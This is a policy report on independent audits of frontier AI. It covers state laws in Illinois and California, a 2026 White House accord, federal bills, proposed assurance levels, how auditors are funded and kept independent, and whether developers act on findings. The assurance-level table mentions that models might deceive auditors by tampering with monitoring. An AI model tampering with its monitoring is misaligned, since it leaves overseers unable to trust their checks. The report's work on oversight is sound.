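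Licensed accountants are the only group the law treats differently. They must still register, but they can meet its independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

To register, auditors pay a fee, list their certifications and describe their methods. Registration does not prove that they are competent, and the agency must state on its website that it does not endorse them. The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own work or discuss a job with the company during the audit, and a firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

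Auditors must list any material gaps in their evidence or access, which would show whether they were able to run the model. But they give their report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

### The White House accord and the federal bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

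The accord does not define independence, so a company could choose a consulting firm that also earns millions from advising it, or a non-profit that takes no payment but needs the company's permission to publish. The Illinois law at least rules out auditors with a financial interest in the company, requires a public summary and lets the state impose fines. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the accord risks devaluing independent verification by endorsing self-regulation. The accord does allow that its promises could later become law.

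Congress has not passed a law on independent verification. In July, Representative Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek's models, license such organisations. Neither had gone further as of October, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

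The June draft would also override some state AI laws and protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection would help evaluators criticise companies that might sue, but would also protect careless evaluators from lawsuits by people who had relied on their work. If Congress required equivalent audits and left state laws in place, Illinois could let developers satisfy its own rule by complying with the federal one.

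### Four levels of assurance

None of these measures settles how deeply an auditor should investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. At each level, the auditor also gets the access listed for all lower levels.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
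| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through black-box access, with filters on or off; its reasoning and the scores behind its word choices; some internal documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months or more | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
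| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; facilities, at short notice | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model under audit is the one customers use. The second check would prevent disputes like the one over which version of Rekognition the researchers had tested.

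An Illinois audit does not fit any one level, because the auditor may see internal documents of the kind that belong to AAL-2 but has no clear right to the black-box access that AAL-1 includes. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit confined to documents would therefore fall short of their minimum. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon.

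They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as the largest fine Illinois can impose for skipping a first audit. Skipping audits every year would be less worthwhile, because later violations carry higher fines and the company would be embarrassed.

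### Who pays and chooses the auditor

In Illinois the company chooses and pays its auditor, and California allows the same. Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still lose the next contract. An auditor with four clients that each pay $1 million could lose a quarter of its income because of one harsh report.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The paper proposes requiring AI companies to pay into a fund and having a separately governed administrator choose and pay the evaluator.

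Parts of this plan have precedents. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to examine a firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the US board that oversees accounting firms, but it is a weaker precedent because its fees pay for supervising the auditors, while public companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

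A compulsory fund would remove the auditor's main reason to please the company, but it would give the fund's administrator great power over a small profession. Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay for audits at the two lower levels, with stronger safeguards at AAL-2, but want AAL-3 audits to be funded by other sources.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. The developers did 68% of them internally. Much of the outside work came from the same few evaluators, some of whom received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. An evaluator with one main donor may avoid subjects that the donor considers unimportant, though this funding pattern does not show that any result was wrong.

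Critics also object to personal and ideological ties between evaluators and AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues write that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with AI company staff, and cite a warning that friendships and similar views of AI risk across the two groups could produce a "monoculture". They give no case in which such ties changed a finding. There is firmer evidence that the need for access affects what evaluators write, since METR and Redwood Research admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced some of their drafting.

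Shared beliefs are more likely to affect which dangers evaluators look for than how they count the results. If nearly everyone in the field worries about biological weapons, few people will check whether a hiring program rejects older applicants. The critics have their own interests. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in evaluation and want the field to cover ordinary business uses. Several people who helped write the assurance levels work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could carry out deeper audits.

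Illinois bars only financial interests between the auditor and the company. California's AB 1405 also covers any "other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which could include a close friendship. A law could not sensibly exclude every auditor who has an opinion about AI. Kalkar and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to write down their plan before testing and record the evidence for each finding. They also suggest using a method from forensic laboratories, which include test cases in routine work without telling the staff. An evaluator might receive a model with a known fault, and the organisers would check whether the evaluator found it.

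### People the laws leave out

The Illinois law concerns only catastrophic risk, so it does not help a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects unfairly, or the employer who bought the program. The employer often cannot commission a good evaluation because the developer holds the necessary information. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithm, and failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to require developers to share information with evaluators of the systems their customers use.

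SB 813 also gives consumer groups and labour organisations less influence over the rules. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency need only consult consumer groups and labour organisations "as appropriate". If the required members make up most of the working groups, they will probably write standards that suit large developers and the evaluators who already work with them.

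Evaluators in poorer countries face a more basic obstacle, a lack of computing resources, which an American register of auditors does not address. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Free credits from a developer help for a while, but the developer can withdraw them.

Unpaid testers in the United States also gain little. Members of the public in Illinois will be able to report serious safety incidents to the state, but none of these state laws gives outside researchers a right to test a model or protects their accounts. None would have helped Reid Southen when Midjourney suspended him.

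### Whether companies act on outside findings

An evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined what happened after outside tests. Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued for white-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard, and they judged that 179 of the 211 involved significant risk.

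Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a definite step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company had to credit the outside finding. They also found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action.

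The 86% figure may include faults that companies fixed, because a company counts as not having responded if it fixes a problem quietly or announces the fix without naming the tester. Companies have reasons to do this, since an acknowledgement might help someone sue them. But if a company never announces a fix, customers cannot tell whether it made one, and evaluators do not know which problems to test again.

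The new state laws only partly ensure that problems are reported and fixed. An Illinois auditor who finds material deviations must include any recommendations for better compliance in the report, and the company must publish the report, with redactions. If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the company does not have to adopt the recommendations, and a model's dangerous ability may never appear in the report if the framework does not cover it. Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to answer each finding in writing, have the evaluator retest any fix, and keep unresolved disputes on the record.
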